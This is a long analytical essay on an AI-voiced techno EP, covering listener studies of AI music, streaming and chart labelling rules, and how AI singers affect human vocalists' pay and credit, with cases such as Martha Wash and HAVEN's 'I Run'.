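The commenter who complained that an AI voice sounds unfeeling already knew that NAVA was an AI singer. Her voice may have sounded different from a woman's, or knowing about the software may have spoiled it for the commenter. Researchers can test the first explanation by playing people unlabelled human and AI recordings and asking which is which. They can test the second by playing everyone the same recording and changing only what they say about its source.

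### Blind tests of whole songs

Deezer, a French streaming service, commissioned the best-known blind test, in which the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries in October 2025. Participants heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% failed. All three tracks were rock. Two were made with AI software and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

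Deezer's announcement doesn't explain the scoring, but if passing meant getting all three tracks right, participants did worse than chance. Only 3% passed, whereas about 12.5% would have passed by tossing a coin for each track. They may have been inclined to believe that any music was human. If they had called each track AI only one time in five, whatever they heard, about 3% would have passed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A "don't know" option could also have lowered the score. Three rock clips are a poor guide to how people would do with other music.

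*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller but more informative test. The researchers paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. Each pair contained one AI song, but listeners could also answer that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. To exclude careless participants, the researchers added a pair in which one song was the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and the other began with a statement that it was not human. They kept 308 people, who each judged four ordinary pairs.

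Participants picked one song as the AI one in 57% of their answers. When the researchers paired songs at random, 53% of those picks were right, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were very similar, 66% were right, rising to 75% for similar songs with lyrics. Hearing two songs in the same style probably helps because listeners can ignore the genre and concentrate on the sound. Counting the answers that didn't pick one song, participants identified the AI song only about a third of the time.

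The 75% is the best evidence here that singing reveals when a song was made with software, though it comes from ten pairs at most. Participants who explained their choices mentioned vocals most often. One noticed the air in a singer's "p"s and "b"s, and another noticed that the usual changes between head voice and chest voice were missing. Vocal, sound and technical clues were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. People who had played an instrument for over ten years also did better, which may be relevant to an audience that includes DJs and producers. The AI songs dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and the test would probably be harder with newer ones.

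In some comparisons, AI songs beat human ones. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a website where visitors hear two songs and choose the one that sounds more realistic. The researchers ranked the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and songs from versions of the generators Riffusion and Udio ranked above the human songs. But "realistic" is ambiguous, and visitors may have preferred a polished AI track to a rough recording by a real band.

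Musical training does not help listeners much in identifying AI music when they hear little except the melody. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 71 musically trained people 18 short melodies, some by a person, some by AI and some by both. The link between the true source and the listeners' guesses was statistically significant but very small. Listeners who recognise an AI song are therefore probably responding more to its sound than to its notes.

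### One voice over a techno track

These scores may not apply to *Azadi*, because de Witte presumably made everything on it except the voice. In a fully generated song, strange drums, muddled lyrics or a thin mix can reveal that software made it. On *Azadi* a listener has only the vocal to judge by, which should make the AI harder to detect.

But the vocal may also be more exposed, because techno tracks often have a breakdown, where the kick drum stops and a voice can be heard almost on its own. An odd breath or a blurred consonant would be easier to notice there than in the middle of a rock song. A producer can cover such faults with echo and distortion, which club listeners are used to hearing on human singers too. De Witte's production could make NAVA harder or easier to detect, depending on how she treated the voice.

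Most research on isolated voices uses speech. *When voices can be cloned* (Niu, Qi and Li, 2026) cites an analysis of many experiments in which people identified fake audio correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners judged a cloned voice to belong to the same person as the original about 80% of the time. They could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Training people to listen for particular clues brought modest gains.

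Singing could be easier to judge than speech because it includes vibrato, phrasing and long notes that software has to get right. In an older experiment with Vocaloid, the software behind Hatsune Miku, listeners noticed differences in how human the singing sounded even when the words, tune and rhythm were the same. But Vocaloid sounds much more artificial than current systems. Niu and colleagues reviewed the research in October 2026 and concluded that nobody had yet established whether people can tell modern singing clones from human singers.

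Software has done much better than people at this task. In one part of a 2024 competition to detect fake singing, the best system had an equal error rate of 1.65%. This means that, when set to make both kinds of mistake equally often, it missed 1.65% of the fakes and mislabeled 1.65% of the real singing as fake. At least with the singing software of that time, the recordings contained traces of AI that most listeners would probably have missed.

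Familiarity with a voice matters too. Niu and colleagues describe a study in which people who knew a speaker could tell the speaker's real voice from a clone, while strangers as a group could not. If Mehr did not copy NAVA's voice from a particular singer, nobody has heard an original to compare it with. Most of de Witte's fans also cannot judge the words. A Persian speaker might notice a missing vowel or a foreign accent that a listener in Ghent would take for style, so the Iranians who embraced the anthem had a better chance of hearing faults than the techno fans.

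A proper test of the complaint that NAVA's voice sounds unfeeling would be fairly simple. An Iranian woman could record the vocals of "Omid" over de Witte's track, and researchers could play her version or NAVA's to people who know neither, without saying who or what is singing. They could ask how much feeling the singing conveys before asking whether it is human. Including both Persian speakers and other techno listeners would show whether understanding the language makes a difference. If both groups found NAVA's version as moving as the woman's, that would be strong evidence against the complaint.

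### The same music with a different label

People often like music less when they believe AI made it, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than the argument over *Azadi* might suggest. For *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), Stammer, Strauss and Knees used 76 instrumental pieces, all made with AI, and randomly divided 178 people into three groups. They told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They asked the third to decide whether each piece was by a human or an AI.

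On a scale from 1 to 5, the pieces scored an average of 2.88 when labelled as AI and 3.18 when presented as soundtracks. Listeners also reported stronger emotions when they thought they were hearing soundtracks, 28.8 out of 100 compared with 23.4. The group that had to guess the source gave almost the same scores as the group with the AI label, so suspecting AI may be enough to put people off. Or the AI label may not have lowered the scores, and the word "soundtrack" may have made the music more attractive by suggesting a film.

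In a further analysis that accounted for each person's attitudes and personality, the label no longer had a statistically significant effect on liking. Stammer and colleagues concluded that attitudes to AI explained most of the difference. That may go too far, because the estimated advantage of the soundtrack label was still 0.21 points, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.43. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no effect or a fairly noticeable one. The choice of software mattered more, with pieces from Suno scoring 0.59 points higher than pieces from Stable Audio, about twice the original effect of the label.

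An AI label may hurt electronic music less than other styles. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews experiments in which telling people that a computer had composed a human-sounding classical piece made them like it less, but had no consistent effect on their liking for electronic music. Listeners may already expect electronic music to sound artificial. Stammer and colleagues looked for such a difference among 15 styles, including trance, and found none, but they had only a handful of pieces in each style. They also mention a study that found a bias against AI among Irish folk musicians, for whom tradition matters a lot. If the same is true of Persian music, Qazvini's anthem was a bigger risk for NAVA than a techno EP.

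None of that music had a singer. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to *Azadi*. They played three songs in Norwegian to 400 English speakers in Britain and the United States, most of whom presumably couldn't understand the words. Half read that a human musician had created and performed the songs, and half that an AI model had. The participants thought the study was about memory, so they had little reason to think about the ethics of AI.

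Whether people believed the singer was an AI or a person made no detectable difference to how moved they felt, how connected they felt to the music, or how beautiful and creative they rated the songs. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. It is still the best available evidence against the idea that simply knowing a singer is artificial makes a song less moving.

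Even if an AI label doesn't reduce listeners' enjoyment, it might reduce how much they imagine. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* reports two studies of the stories people imagine while listening. In the first, all the music was by human composers, but people imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they suspected that a computer had composed it. In the second, researchers credited the same music to a human or to AI, and the AI label had the same effect whether or not it was true. If this also happens when listeners know that a singer is artificial, *Azadi* could succeed on a dance floor but fail to convey the stories de Witte promised.

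Disliking a piece can also lead people to think it sounds artificial. In Stammer and colleagues' study, people who were told nothing about the source usually thought the pieces they liked sounded human (a correlation of 0.78). *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a similar pattern for visual art. A fan may therefore call NAVA's singing machine-like partly because they dislike it.

### A good cause and a human author

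Fans of *Azadi* also knew who had made the record and that it was for a good cause. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a political purpose changes how people respond to an AI singer.

Fleckenstein and colleagues came closest, because their participants also read, before each song, about the musician or AI model doing something good, bad or neutral. Bad behaviour lowered every rating, about as much for the AI as for the human. So people's moral judgements can affect how a song sounds to them even when they think the singer is a machine. A fan who believes de Witte did wrong by not hiring an Iranian woman might sincerely find the record colder than a fan who admires the donation does.

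But the descriptions in that experiment were about personal behaviour, and supporting a cause may affect listeners differently. Researchers could play "Omid" to four groups, each hearing the singer described as either a woman or an AI, and the record as either a benefit for Femena or an ordinary release. If the cause raised ratings more for the AI version than for the human one, de Witte's explanation would be helping people accept NAVA. If it raised them less for the AI version, listeners would seem to be bothered by the use of an AI singer to address a real injustice.

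Surveys give some idea of how much listeners care about human authorship. In the second Deezer and Ipsos survey, 54% of people said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, according to Deezer (2026). Using AI to produce, mix or master a track was acceptable to 45%. *Azadi* lies between these cases, since de Witte is closely involved but AI supplies the most human-sounding part. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which Americans disliked fully AI-generated music more than partial uses, such as AI vocals, but were on balance uncomfortable with both.

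### What people say and what they play

Opinion has been moving against AI music. In the Luminate survey, net interest in it fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, although about a third of people were indifferent. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 69% thought that fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. The share of streaming users who would listen to such music even once, out of curiosity, fell from 66% to 61% in a year. Many more people were trying AI during this time, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason for their dislike.

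Attitudes also vary by country. In Brazil, 61% of people thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed. In the United States, the figure fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. The survey did not include Belgium or Iran. De Witte tours internationally, so reactions to *Azadi* could be quite different from one festival to the next.

In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined in October from other services and found at least one such track in 57% of them. This suggests that many people play AI music without knowing it. But the 57% includes libraries with only one such track, and Deezer's detection software is more likely to flag a track wrongly in a large library, so the figure doesn't mean these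 people listen to much AI music.

Deezer's other figures seem to suggest the opposite. The company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, but they account for only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Even that share overstates their popularity, because up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload huge numbers of songs and use automated accounts to play them and collect the royalties.

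These figures don't show that hardly anyone will listen to *Azadi*. Most of those 90,000 tracks start with no audience, and a new song by an unknown human would also get few plays. The AI tracks compete with decades of older music, and Deezer lowers their share further by keeping them out of its recommendations. De Witte's fame gives *Azadi* a much better start, and since she made the music herself, the EP probably wouldn't count towards the 1–3%.

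AI acts can also find real audiences. DW reports that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-generated act, topped an American chart of country song downloads in November 2025. Few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with modest sales. NAVA's anthem is a better example for this dispute because millions of people watched it knowing that she was an AI singer.

Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like as they would any others, but that "there is much less attachment to AI artists" (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*). The weaker attachment may matter less for *Azadi* than for NAVA's solo career, because techno fans are mainly attached to de Witte. De Witte's streaming figures could show whether people who tried the EP came back to it as often as people who tried *Amor*.

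### How shops and streaming services would class *Azadi*

Deezer has labelled fully AI-generated music since June 2025. It finds the tracks with its own software, which recognises the output of generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer leaves these tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts, and was due to add a switch in December 2026 that also removes them from a user's search results. The switch would not affect music made with some help from AI, which Lanternier says is harder to detect.

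Under these rules *Azadi* should count as AI-assisted, so Deezer would not label it as AI, and people who had switched off AI music would still find it. But Deezer could label and hide the anthem if Mehr generated the whole recording with a program like Suno. Deezer's software could conceivably flag *Azadi* too if the voice triggered it strongly enough, though de Witte's own production makes this less likely.

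In the 2026 survey, 80% agreed that services should label AI-assisted music as well as fully AI-generated music. But "AI-assisted" could describe both a record by a human singer whose producer used AI to remove background noise and a record with no human singer at all. A general label may also soon be of little use because AI tools are becoming so common. Euronews' *Une étude révèle que près de 40 % de la musique sortie* (2026) reports a study that found nearly 40% of the music released in July 2026 had used AI. An "AI vocals" label would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to play *Azadi*.

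Spotify's system could in principle provide this. It lets labels and distributors declare whether they used AI for vocals, instruments or production, following a standard from DDEX, an industry body that sets formats for music data. But Wieduwilt points out in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter* that disclosure is voluntary and users cannot filter out AI music. KNTXT would have little to lose by declaring the AI vocals, since de Witte has already announced them on Facebook.

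Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists and labels, is stricter. In January 2026 it banned music that AI had generated wholly or in substantial part. The AI lead vocal on all three tracks of *Azadi* could well count as a substantial part, so Bandcamp might remove the EP if KNTXT sold it there. De Witte could argue that she made most of what people hear. The outcome would depend on whether Bandcamp's staff gave more weight to how much of a track AI had generated or to how important that part was.

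Many techno DJs buy their music from Beatport, where they choose tracks mainly by artist, genre, tempo and a short preview. A DJ who had missed the news would not know from the name NAVA that the singer is an AI, and could easily mistake her for the human Nava. KNTXT could prevent this by putting "AI vocals" in the track title, where shops usually print "remix" or "extended mix". The information would then stay with the file when a DJ copied it to a USB stick, and clubgoers could find it later by looking up the track.

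## What AI singers do to vocalists' work and credit

If KNTXT had hired a woman to sing *Azadi*, she could have earned money from it in several ways, some lasting for years. Her name would also have been on a record by one of techno's most popular DJs, which could have been worth more to her than the fee. A vocalist loses that opportunity to an AI singer only if the producer would otherwise have hired somebody, which is much harder to establish.

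### How a vocalist earns from a dance track

The simplest payment is a session fee, which a producer or label pays for the recording whether or not anybody plays the track. Dance producers usually agree these fees in private, but SAG-AFTRA, the American union for singers and actors, publishes minimum rates for labels that have signed its contract. According to its *2021 - 2026 Sound Recordings Code Rates*, the minimum for a solo singer in 2026 is $316. Under the union's *Sound Recordings Code*, a singer gets this amount per hour or per "side", whichever comes to more. A side is one vocal part on a track of up to four and a half minutes. An overdub, an extra part sung over the first, counts as another side, and a longer track, up to nine minutes, counts double. The label also contributes 13.5% of the fee towards health insurance and retirement.

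A featured vocalist can also negotiate a share of the income from the recording, sometimes in place of part of the fee. If she wrote some of the words or melody, she also earns money as a songwriter, because a song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. The Government of Canada's *2021 Study of the economic impacts of music streaming* (2021) therefore treats songwriters, publishers, performers and record labels as four kinds of rights holder. One person can be several of these, as with de Witte, who makes the music and owns the label.

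Performers can also earn royalties when somebody plays their recording in public or on the radio. The rules vary by country, and in the United States they favour singers with a prominent credit. Of every $100 that American digital radio pays out after administration costs, $50 goes to the owner of the recording, $45 to the featured artists and $5 to all the session singers and musicians. If de Witte split the artists' share equally with a featured vocalist, each would get $22.50. A vocalist credited as a session singer could claim only part of the $5.

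She might not even get that if nobody published her name. The fund that pays American session singers looks for them in the credits on sites such as Discogs and AllMusic, according to Dae Bogan Music's *Metadata And Money*.

A singer can also record phrases for a sample pack, a collection of sounds that producers buy and use in their own tracks. She typically gets a single fee or a small share of the pack's sales. A producer who has a hit with her voice usually owes her nothing more and doesn't have to name her.

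NAVA can't receive any of these payments, but people involved with her can. Mehr can charge for the use of his character, and whoever wrote the lyrics can claim a songwriter's share. Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet and generates the music with Suno, reportedly got a $3 million deal from Hallwood Media.

### What a singer might have earned from a three-track EP

Under the American union's rates, a singer who recorded one vocal part for each of three short tracks in 2026 would get at least $948, or $316 per side. The label would pay about $128 more in contributions. If each track lasted five minutes and had two overdubs, it would count as six sides, and the minimum fee for the EP would be 18 × $316, or $5,688. KNTXT is a Belgian label and presumably not bound by the union's contract, so these figures are only a guide to what de Witte might have paid.

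The royalties depend on the deal and on how often people play the EP. In a hypothetical example, streaming brings in $4 per thousand plays for the recording and $1 for the song. The singer gets a quarter of the recording income and wrote half of each song. The example leaves out downloads, radio and club play.

| Payment to the singer | 1 million plays | 10 million plays |
|---|---|---|
| Session fee, one part per track | $948 | $948 |
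| Quarter of the recording income | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Half of the songwriting income | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total | $2,448 | $15,948 |

On these assumptions, the royalties would exceed the lower fee after about 632,000 plays and the higher one after about 3.8 million. A singer who expected a small audience would do better to take the fee, but on a record by a DJ as famous as de Witte, she might reasonably prefer the royalties.

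De Witte's pledge to give the proceeds to Femena complicates the comparison, because paying a singer may reduce the donation. A million plays would earn the recording $4,000. If KNTXT deducted a $948 fee and the singer kept her quarter share, Femena would receive $2,052. With an AI singer and no payment to Mehr, Femena would receive the full $4,000.

This is an advantage of using NAVA, but de Witte could easily have achieved the same with a human singer. She could have paid the fee herself, and the singer could have waived her share of the recording income, as many musicians do on charity records. Femena would then have received the same $4,000, and the singer would still have had $948 and a credit. The singer might have kept her songwriting income too, because collecting societies normally pay writers directly rather than through the label.

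### Marion Di Napoli and *Sanctum*

The publicity for de Witte's 2024 EP *Sanctum* shows how a credit can make a vocalist easy to find. Electronic Groove's *Listen to Charlotte de Witte’s new release ‘Sanctum’* names Marion Di Napoli directly under the headline, and Mixmag NL's *Charlotte de Witte releases brand new “Sanctum” EP* (2024) reports that her voice is on all three tracks. On "Fourth Dimension" de Witte looped her voice over a driving techno beat, and on the ambient "Fugato" Di Napoli mostly coos.

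Di Napoli later released her first solo EP, *Fade Away*, on RPM, an imprint of KNTXT. In DVOX Mag's *Marion Di Napoli launches first release on Charlotte de Witte's RPM*, de Witte says it is "amazing to see her take center stage" after featuring on the three *Sanctum* tracks. Di Napoli had already worked as a producer and DJ under the name La Kajofol, and might have found a label anyway. But the order of events suggests that singing for de Witte helped, and an Iranian singer on *Azadi* could have hoped for something similar.

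DVOX Mag describes Di Napoli's contribution to *Sanctum* as "original vocal samples". De Witte may therefore have cut up and rearranged Di Napoli's recordings instead of asking her to perform finished songs. Software can probably replace short, looped phrases like these more easily than a long sung story, because club listeners hear the phrases partly as texture. De Witte still credited Di Napoli as a featured artist on every track. Neither publication reports her fee or any songwriting share.

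### Uncredited voices in house music

Dance producers were using women's voices without proper credit long before AI. In 1989 the Italian group Black Box had a British number one with "Ride on Time", built around samples of Loleatta Holloway's 1980 disco track "Love Sensation". A French model, Katrin Quinol, mimed to Holloway's voice in the video. Holloway took legal action and received an undisclosed sum. The group also released a version in which Heather Small, later the singer of M People, re-sang the vocal.

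Black Box then did much the same to Martha Wash, who had sung "It's Raining Men" as half of the Weather Girls. Producers often hired Wash to sing parts, according to the ABA Journal. She sang on several Black Box songs and on a hit by Seduction, and had no reason to expect them to leave out her name, as Far Out's *How Martha Wash changed music forever* explains.

In autumn 1990, while Wash was starting a lawsuit over the Black Box records, C+C Music Factory released "Gonna Make You Sweat (Everybody Dance Now)". Stereogum's *Everybody Everybody (But One) Dance Now* reports that the producers took the lead vocal from her demo recordings, left her out of the credits and had another singer, Zelma Davis, mime in the video. Rolling Stone's *Martha Wash* describes her voice as famous although she herself was not.

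Wash's case against C+C Music Factory's producers was still unresolved in June 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992). Sony, the group's label, settled in 1994 and asked MTV to add a notice to the video crediting Wash with the vocals and Davis with "visualization". RCA, Black Box's American label, had settled earlier and given Wash a recording contract.

Wash's out-of-court settlements bound only the people who signed them, so they can't by themselves have made vocal credits compulsory, although people often say she did that. But they showed labels that hiding a singer could be expensive and embarrassing. Practice was already changing in 1991, when Marky Mark and the Funky Bunch used Holloway's voice on "Good Vibrations", credited her and put her in the video. The song reached number one in the United States.

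As with these records, the woman people see on *Azadi* did not sing what they hear. But Black Box let the public believe that Quinol was singing, whereas de Witte announced that NAVA was an AI. Wash and Holloway could also recognise their own voices and prove that the recordings were theirs. If NAVA's voice was made from many singers' recordings, those singers probably couldn't recognise themselves in it, and so couldn't ask for a credit as Wash did.

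### HAVEN's "I Run"

The dispute over HAVEN's "I Run" combined the old problem with the new technology. HAVEN is two British producers, Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue. Walker sang the original vocal and used Suno to turn it into a woman's voice. According to Complete Music Update, he told Billboard that he had asked for a "soulful" sound. He has denied trying to imitate Jorja Smith.

Many listeners thought they were hearing an unreleased song by Smith, and the producers encouraged the confusion. They promoted it with the hashtag #JorjaSmith and never said in their videos that the singer was someone else, as The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports. Smith posted a video, since deleted, saying it wasn't her. US streams of the song kept growing, from about 290,000 over four days at the start of November 2025 to more than 3.5 million over the same days a week later.

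Record industry bodies and Smith's side then asked streaming services to take the song down for copyright infringement and impersonation, and most had done so by 18 November. Billboard kept it off its main American chart. By the end of the month, HAVEN had released a new version with Kaitlin Aragon, an American singer whom the producers found through her TikTok cover of the song.

Smith's label, FAMM, claims that the new version also infringes her rights, as Townsend (2025) reports in *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*. FAMM believes that AI trained on Smith's songs also generated the lyrics and melody. If it can prove this, it wants her co-writers to receive royalties in proportion to how many of her songs each of them worked on. The producers say that they used AI only to change the sound of the voice. If they are right, replacing the vocal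 removed most of the problem.

FAMM also said that Walker had invited Smith to sing on a remix, and saw the invitation as an attempt to legitimize the track after the fact. Smith would have been paid, but she would have had to choose between joining a record that already sounded like her and letting it compete with her.

Aragon gained a large audience from the song. By May 2026 she had more than eight million monthly listeners on Spotify, and her ten most popular tracks there were all versions of "I Run". Her success shows how much a singer can miss out on when a producer generates the voice on a track that becomes popular. It is weak evidence of what an ordinary vocal credit is worth, because it depended on an existing hit.

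When Walker, the producer of "I Run", could no longer use the AI vocal, he worked with a singer rather than release an instrumental or go back to his own unaltered voice. But by then he had a hit to rescue, and listeners expected a woman's voice. He might not have worked with a singer if the track had been unknown.

De Witte is under much less pressure to make such a change. Nobody appears to have accused NAVA of sounding like a particular singer, and KNTXT has not presented her as one. The main complaint about *Azadi* is that a singer lost an opportunity, which streaming services have no rule against.

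### Union contracts and chart rules

The American singers' union has reduced how much large labels can save by using AI vocals. Under the contract described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), "singer" refers only to humans. A label that wants to release an AI copy of a singer's voice normally needs her written consent for each project. If she is a session singer, the label must also pay her for at least three sides, or $948 at the 2026 rate.

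The contract also covers purely synthetic vocals, which don't copy anyone in particular. For these, the label pays streaming royalties into a fund for session performers "as though a human performer had voiced the track". This compensates singers as a group for some of what they lose, but it doesn't replace the session fee, and no individual singer gets a credit that could bring her more work. If KNTXT had signed the contract, the money would have helped American session singers much more than Iranian ones.

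The contract binds Warner, Sony, Universal, Disney and most of their subsidiaries, according to SAG-AFTRA, and it expires on 31 December 2026. American instrumentalists want stronger terms in their own agreement, and on 20 October 2026 their union, the American Federation of Musicians, launched a campaign for consent, credit and payment when companies use members' music for AI. The union was due to resume talks with the big labels in November, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). Neither agreement would much help a singer who hopes to work for a small techno label in Europe.

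Chart rules protect vocalists even less. Australia's official charts barred wholly AI-generated songs in August 2026, after an argument over an AI-assisted cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that had reached number four. Songs must now be "substantially human made", according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Australian Charts After Madonna Cover Reaches No. 4* (2026). *Azadi* could plausibly qualify, since de Witte presumably made everything except the voice. Such a rule protects human musicians from competition with songs made entirely by AI, but a producer can still replace the singer with an AI voice and stay in the chart.

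### Evidence on income and jobs

In December 2024 CISAC, the international body for societies that collect songwriters' and composers' royalties, published the best-known estimate of the damage, a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy. The consultancy predicted that by 2028 AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk and AI-generated music would bring in about 20% of streaming services' music revenue.

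There is reason for some caution about the forecast, because CISAC campaigns for the people whose losses it was predicting. The 24% figure is for writers, so a singer who doesn't write could lose more or less. The streaming part of the forecast looks high so far, because fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. But Deezer is one service, and the forecast has two years left to run. Deezer's figure also leaves out records on which AI replaces only the voice, so a vocalist could lose a lot of work without any change in that percentage.

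Nobody appears to have published 2026 figures on how many session singers have lost work to AI. General employment statistics are of little help. In the United States, they group singers with instrumentalists, and the main survey of employers leaves out the self-employed. A freelance singer who went from 40 sessions a year to 20 would still call herself a singer, so the drop would not appear as a lost job.

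Producers' statements suggest that some singers are losing work. Diplo has said he no longer needs anybody to sing, though one producer's preference can't show how common the change is. Demo singing is probably more exposed than featured vocals, because a songwriter who only wants to show a tune to a label has little reason to care who sings it. The public never hears these demos, so lost work there would be easy to miss. It could also affect singers' later careers, because demos give them practice and contacts.

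The health and retirement contributions that American labels pay on session fees would be a better source, because they document paid singing even when the singer isn't credited. If contributions for session singers fell sharply while labels released as many songs with vocals as before, AI would be a likely cause. Most techno labels don't pay these contributions, so researchers would need another method for releases like *Azadi*.

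### What an AI vocal replaces

Supporters of AI vocals can reply that many producers would never have hired a singer. A producer with no budget might otherwise have used a phrase from a sample pack, sung the part badly or released an instrumental. This argument is stronger for techno than for most genres, because many techno tracks have no vocals, and no singer loses a fee when a producer adds an AI voice to a track that would otherwise have been instrumental.

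Replacing a vocal sample with an AI voice is more harmful, because a singer recorded the sample. She may already have received all the money she will ever get from that sample pack, but if producers stop buying vocal samples, companies will stop commissioning new ones. The loss would be small for each track and spread across singers the public has never heard of.

Researchers could estimate how often AI vocals replace hired singers, replace samples or are added to otherwise instrumental tracks by comparing techno releases from before and after AI vocals became common. Suppose that of 1,000 releases from 2023, 200 had a hired singer, 300 had sampled vocals and 500 had no vocals, while of 1,000 releases from 2027, 150 had a hired singer, 200 had sampled vocals, 450 had no vocals and 200 had AI vocals. The simplest explanation would be that AI vocals had replaced a hired singer on about 50 releases,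 replaced samples on 100 and been added to 50 that would have had no vocals.

Other changes in taste could produce the same totals, so the researchers should follow the same producers over time and ask what they would have done without the software. They would also need to know which vocals were AI, and many producers don't say. Session invoices would help confirm the answers, because a producer who uses AI has a reason to claim he would never have hired anyone.

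The best guide to de Witte's practice is *Sanctum* and *Amor*, two EPs that each feature one credited woman's voice on all three tracks. Hiring a singer for *Azadi* would therefore have been normal for her, and it is fairly plausible that NAVA took a role a human could have had, unless de Witte built the EP around the character from the start. Dated project files could largely settle the question. There was a job for a singer if de Witte had nearly finished the tracks and left room for a voice before she contacted Mehr, but probably not if NAVA's vocals came first and she wrote the music around them.
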